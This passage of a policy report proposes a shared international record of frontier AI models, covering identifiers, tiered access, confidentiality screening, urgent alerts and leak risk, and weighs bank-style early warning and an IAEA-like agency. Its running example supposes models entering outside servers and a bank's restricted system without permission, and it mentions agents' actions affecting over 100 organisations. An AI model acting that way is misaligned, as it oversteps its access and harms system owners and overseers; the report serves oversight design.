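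The timing of confidentiality checks also matters. IOSCO and the FDA checked whether a partner could lawfully keep information confidential before sharing any with it, whereas governments signed the AI agreements of 2026 first and left that question for later. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose co-leads work in Beijing and at the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fourteen had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international AI mechanisms, but only seven had them for notifying other countries of risks and only six for reporting incidents and near misses. These figures would not include secret channels.

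AI laws fine companies that file false records but set no penalty for a foreign authority that leaks records. The Egmont Group can suspend an authority that is careless with shared information but has no direct power over banks. A shared model record would need penalties for companies that file false records and for authorities that leak records.

### Assembling the record

Most of the parts needed for a shared model record already exist somewhere. The best combination is probably to pool the basic entries, keep confidential files with the home authority until someone requests them, and send urgent warnings without waiting for a request.

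| Part | Case behind it | What law already provides | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Legal Entity Identifier | Filing numbers for Chinese services | One code per model across countries, with version and parent |
| Few fields | McKernon registry, cut down | EU documentation, which the developer keeps | Sending the fields to an authority unasked |
| Update events | China's filings | EU notice of large models within two weeks; Chinese changes within ten working days | Updates for internal use, new versions and wider access |
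| Three tiers of access | Thurnherr's tiers, BIS hub | Confidentiality duties in the EU and US states | The tiers |
| Screening of members | IOSCO | The EU's demand for adequate confidentiality | A joint procedure |
| Use limitation | IOSCO, FDA | Little that binds an AI authority abroad | A common list of purposes |
| Originator consent | Egmont Group | An EU rule for other digital products, from December 2027 | The same rule for AI, across borders |
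| Urgent alerts | Device regulators | Room for warnings in the EU AI Act | A duty to send them, with a deadline |

The identifier would be a random code that stays with the model even if the developer renames it or another company buys it. If the developer trains the model further and replaces the old version, K7Q4-1 becomes K7Q4-2. If the developer uses K7Q4's weights or answers to make a separate model, the new model gets its own code and its entry lists K7Q4 as the parent. This would apply however little compute the new model took, so small derivatives could not escape the record by falling below the compute thresholds. McKernon and colleagues would also issue digital certificates to developers so a bank could confirm that a product is registered.

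The list of fields should be short. Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared 8,368 records of governments' own AI systems across 72 countries and found that registers with many fields often had a lot of missing data. Frontier developers can afford better record-keeping than most public agencies, but they also have more reason to withhold information. Das and Guha add that registers can only work together if they share clear definitions and preserve the source of their information. Each field should therefore show who supplied the information, who checked it and when, so that nobody mistakes a copied claim for a confirmed one.

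Access would depend on the harm a leak could do:

- **Public:** the code and version, product names, the developer's Legal Entity Identifier, the home authority, the release date, and whether the model is still on sale.
- **Members:** parent models, a range for training compute, the start of internal use, the tools and networks the model can reach, which outsiders tested it and with what access, and a line on each incident.
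- **Named recipients:** technical documentation, full test results, incident files and unrepaired weaknesses, for an authority that explains why it needs them.

Regulators in other fields already divide information in this way. McKernon and colleagues point out that the EU publishes the classification and labelling of registered chemicals but keeps their full composition secret, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) restricts most of its data on nuclear material to authorised staff and member states. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence, although the two carry very different risks.

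Even the existence of an unreleased model may be secret, so only the home authority would see its entry until the company sells the model or a derivative. Members would still receive alerts, whether or not the model is on sale.

The developer would update the entry when training ends, when internal use begins, at release and withdrawal, after an incident, and whenever it gives the model much wider access to tools or networks. It would add each new version of the model on the day that version goes into use and confirm the whole entry twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues suggest.

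Members could screen applicants with a version of IOSCO's questions, and give those that failed a list of the laws to change. An AI institute without regulatory powers could receive entries through its country's regulator. IOSCO also pressed reluctant members without expelling them. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reports that IOSCO stopped members that had not signed from nominating candidates for leadership positions. A group that depended on US membership would need similarly mild sanctions.

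Members could use the information to protect people and computer systems, supervise products on sale, and punish harm in their own country, but they would need the sender's consent for any other use. The EU has accepted such a rule for its own authorities in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under the Act, an authority may not disclose what another gave it in confidence unless the other agrees beforehand (Hannes Snellman's copy of the text).

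Alerts have a slightly better legal basis in the EU than complete files do. Under Article 78(4) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the secrecy rules do not affect authorities' existing rights and duties to spread warnings, including across borders. The provision creates no new power or deadline, so members would have to agree on a deadline, such as 24 hours after the home authority learns that a model has entered an outside system without permission.

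### One model from training to incident

Suppose the company in the running example registers its large model as K7Q4 and the smaller one it sells abroad as R2M9. Every country involved is a member, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The company discovers each incident on the day it happens.

| Date | Event | Home authority receives | Forty host authorities receive | AI institute elsewhere receives |
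|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Training of K7Q4-1 ends | The entry, within two weeks | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 February | Internal use begins | The date, and the tools and networks it can reach | Nothing | Access for testing, if the developer agrees |
| 10 May | K7Q4-1 enters an outside server | The developer's report, by 13 May | An alert, by 14 May | The alert, through its regulator |
| 1 September | R2M9-1 goes on sale in forty countries | Its entry, naming K7Q4-1 as the parent | Public and member entries for both models | The same entries |
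| 15 September | Further training produces R2M9-2 | The new version, its compute and new tests | The updated member entry, that day | The same, and a reason to repeat its tests |
| 22 September | R2M9-2 enters a restricted system at a bank | An alert from the bank's supervisor, by 23 September; the developer's report, by 25 September | An alert, by 23 September, to the other 39 | The alert |

The May alert gives the model's code, the time of the intrusion, the signs it left and whether it has stopped. It leaves out the method of attack and the name of the developer. When R2M9 goes on sale in September, the bank's supervisor sees that R2M9's parent model has the same code as the one in the alert. The supervisor can then ask its banks where they use the product and what it can access. This might not have prevented the break-in, but the supervisor would have had three weeks to prepare.

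After the break-in, the supervisor asks the home authority for the May incident file and the related tests and logs. The supervisor can use them to fine the developer over the bank incident without asking again, but it would need consent to give them to its trade ministry, which might want to help a local competitor.

The September update shows why deadlines matter. Under China's limit of ten working days, the developer could have waited until 29 September to report the new version, a week after it reached the bank. During that week, the supervisor would have been reading about a model that was no longer running.

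The example assumes an unusually attentive company. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. With the same delay here, the alert would arrive on 7 July, eight weeks before R2M9 goes on sale. That would still be useful to the bank's supervisor, but the owners of other servers would have had no warning until then. The record would also fail if the company left out the parent model, and probably only an inspection in the home country could reveal the omission.

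### The risk of leaks

Every additional recipient is another place from which a secret can escape. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two recipients, 18% with ten and 55% with forty. Over five years, the chance with ten recipients would rise to 64%. Sending every file to every member would therefore probably lead to a leak before long.

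The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% yearly chance that a given recipient leaks, which nobody has measured for AI authorities. If that chance is 0.5%, the yearly chance of at least one leak among ten recipients is about 5%. If it is 5%, the chance is about 40%. Recipients also differ, and one careless authority can add more risk than nine careful ones. Leaks are not independent if members use the same software. In the extreme case where a single flaw exposes either all ten recipients or none, the yearly chance of a leak stays at 2%, but any leak exposes all ten recipients' files at once. The calculation also leaves out leaks from the developer and the home authority.

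Tiers reduce the damage from leaks more than they reduce the number of leaks. As an illustration, assume a leak of the full file does 100 units of damage and a leak of a member entry does 1. If all forty host authorities hold the full file, the expected damage is about 55 units a year (0.55 × 100). If all forty hold the member entry and only two hold the full file, it is about 4.5 (0.55 × 1 + 0.04 × 100). These weights are invented, and a member entry that revealed an embarrassing parent model could do more than 1 unit of damage. But the conclusion holds even if the weights change a lot, as long as the full file is much more dangerous than the entry.

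Deleting files would also help. If the two recipients keep the file for three months instead of a year, the chance of a leak falls from 4% to about 1%. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires authorities to delete data they no longer need for the purpose they obtained it for, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, so an EU authority would need to justify keeping a permanent entry. This should be easy for a model's code and parent, because any later incident could make them relevant, but much harder for a list of weaknesses the developer has repaired.

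### Would companies report less?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. It says companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining an exchange also exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum doesn't discuss penalties abroad, but a company that worries about sharing information with one regulator would presumably worry more if forty regulators received it.

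The Forum represents the companies that would pay the fines, but its argument is plausible, especially for near misses that outsiders would never discover. Members could agree not to use a near miss as evidence for a fine if nobody was harmed and the developer reported it within 72 hours of discovery. They could still punish harm and concealment. Companies would know that this protection was incomplete, because an authority could still investigate with its own powers.

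The Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets them use the information they receive from each other only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The Forum says this has already led to concrete improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies share.

It also warns that broad reporting duties can make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. This is a fair criticism of any rule that requires a new alert for every intrusion. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of what its agents had done, and sending forty countries a separate alert for each organisation would have meant more than 4,000 messages. Authorities should instead send one alert for each model and type of behaviour, then add new cases to it. The first version should contain only known facts because,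 as the Forum notes, setting a deadline as if the analysis were already finished leads to unreliable reports.

### Rivals and small states

Rival governments are unlikely to exchange complete records, and no rule on confidentiality will change that. The United States and China could still send each other notices with a random code for each model. Other countries could start sharing records without either of them, using the information developers must file to sell in those countries. The EU's powers would make such a group worthwhile, but the group's records would contain little about American models used internally, the information its members would find hardest to get any other way.

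A common format may be easier to agree on than common membership. The World Internet Conference recommends shared fields for incident reports, cross-border contact points, and agreed boundaries between confidential and public information. Experts from Chinese and Western organisations contributed to its report but did not speak for their governments. If American and Chinese authorities used the same fields in their domestic records, they could exchange part of a record in an emergency without first arguing about what counts as an incident.

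A small state would probably gain more than a large one from the basic entries and alerts, because a company can ignore its demands and it can't afford to test every model itself. It may still doubt that membership is worth the trouble, since it has no frontier developer and perhaps nobody who can read a test report. In return for the entries and alerts, it could report which hospitals and banks use each model and what goes wrong there. A state that can't pass the screening would get much less, so authorities should write a version of each alert that is safe to send to non-members, whose servers also need protection.

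### An early-warning system modelled on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the closest published alternative, an early-warning system for models that companies use internally. It borrows from the rules regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send reports in a common format to a national coordinator. The coordinator would rank each report by severity and pass it to a standing group of specialists in cyber-attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft of models. Each group would agree its first steps in advance. Coordinators in different countries would use the same format and recognise one another's work.

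A coordinator would make somebody responsible for fixing a problem, which a shared record does not do by itself. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as the same jailbreak working on models from two developers. A record organised by model and parent would not show this pattern, because the two models may be unrelated. Adding a standard code for the type of weakness would be an easy remedy.

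Mehta would also calculate three scores. One, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, for its autonomy and for its reach into other systems. A model with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 scores 2.4 × 10²⁴. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, the score becomes 1.44 × 10²⁵. That is a sixfold increase without any retraining, which is a good reason to treat wider access as an update event.

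The second score counts hours of testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester has full access to the model's internals, but as 20 if the tester uses the ordinary product. The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Companies with worse scores would have to do more testing or restrict the model further.

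Regulators would do better to record the facts behind these scores than the scores themselves. Two officials could agree on which networks a model can reach and still disagree about whether its reach is 0.1 or 0.3. Mehta accepts that nobody can audit capability the way they audit a balance sheet, that AI changes faster than credit, and that no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail. The scores could therefore create false confidence. Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot and test the system in exercises, which nobody appears to have done yet.

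Mehta also warns that a government could lawfully receive safety reports and then use them to spy on companies' capabilities, or to punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. The calculation of leaks does not include this danger. Mehta's remedies include penalties for using reports for other purposes and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it. Both would suit a shared record, though a government determined to abuse the record might also control the legislature.

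### A central international agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes much further and proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. In time, its inspectors might enter data centres. The paper contrasts this with another proposal, an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as international bodies assess countries' rules on aviation or money laundering. Screening the members of a shared record is closer to the second proposal, because it tests a country's laws and leaves that country to check the companies.

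The largest gap in the shared record is that a host authority has to trust what the home authority says, and an agency with inspectors could fill it. Critics object that states do not agree on how dangerous AI is, that software is much harder to control than nuclear material, and that the IAEA has failed. The paper answers that tests will supply evidence about the danger, that training needs enormous and visible data centres, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The answer about data centres works well for large training runs but less well for derivative models, which need little compute. An inspector who counts chips also would not learn that a model had entered somebody's server. The paper concedes that its case would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

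States would also need a reason to admit inspectors. The paper proposes letting only countries that comply import the most advanced chips. That might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad, but it gives the United States much less reason to open its own companies to inspection.

The paper expects such institutions to take years or decades, and early progress has been uneven. In 2024 it predicted that AI institutes would want to tell one another when a company planned to begin a training run. By late 2026 they were openly exchanging methods, but there was little public sign that they were exchanging this kind of information. A shared record requires less of governments, because each keeps its own files and inspectors. If the record worked, participating governments could later let a small international team compare a random sample of entries with developers' logs, at the developers'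 premises and with the home government's consent.
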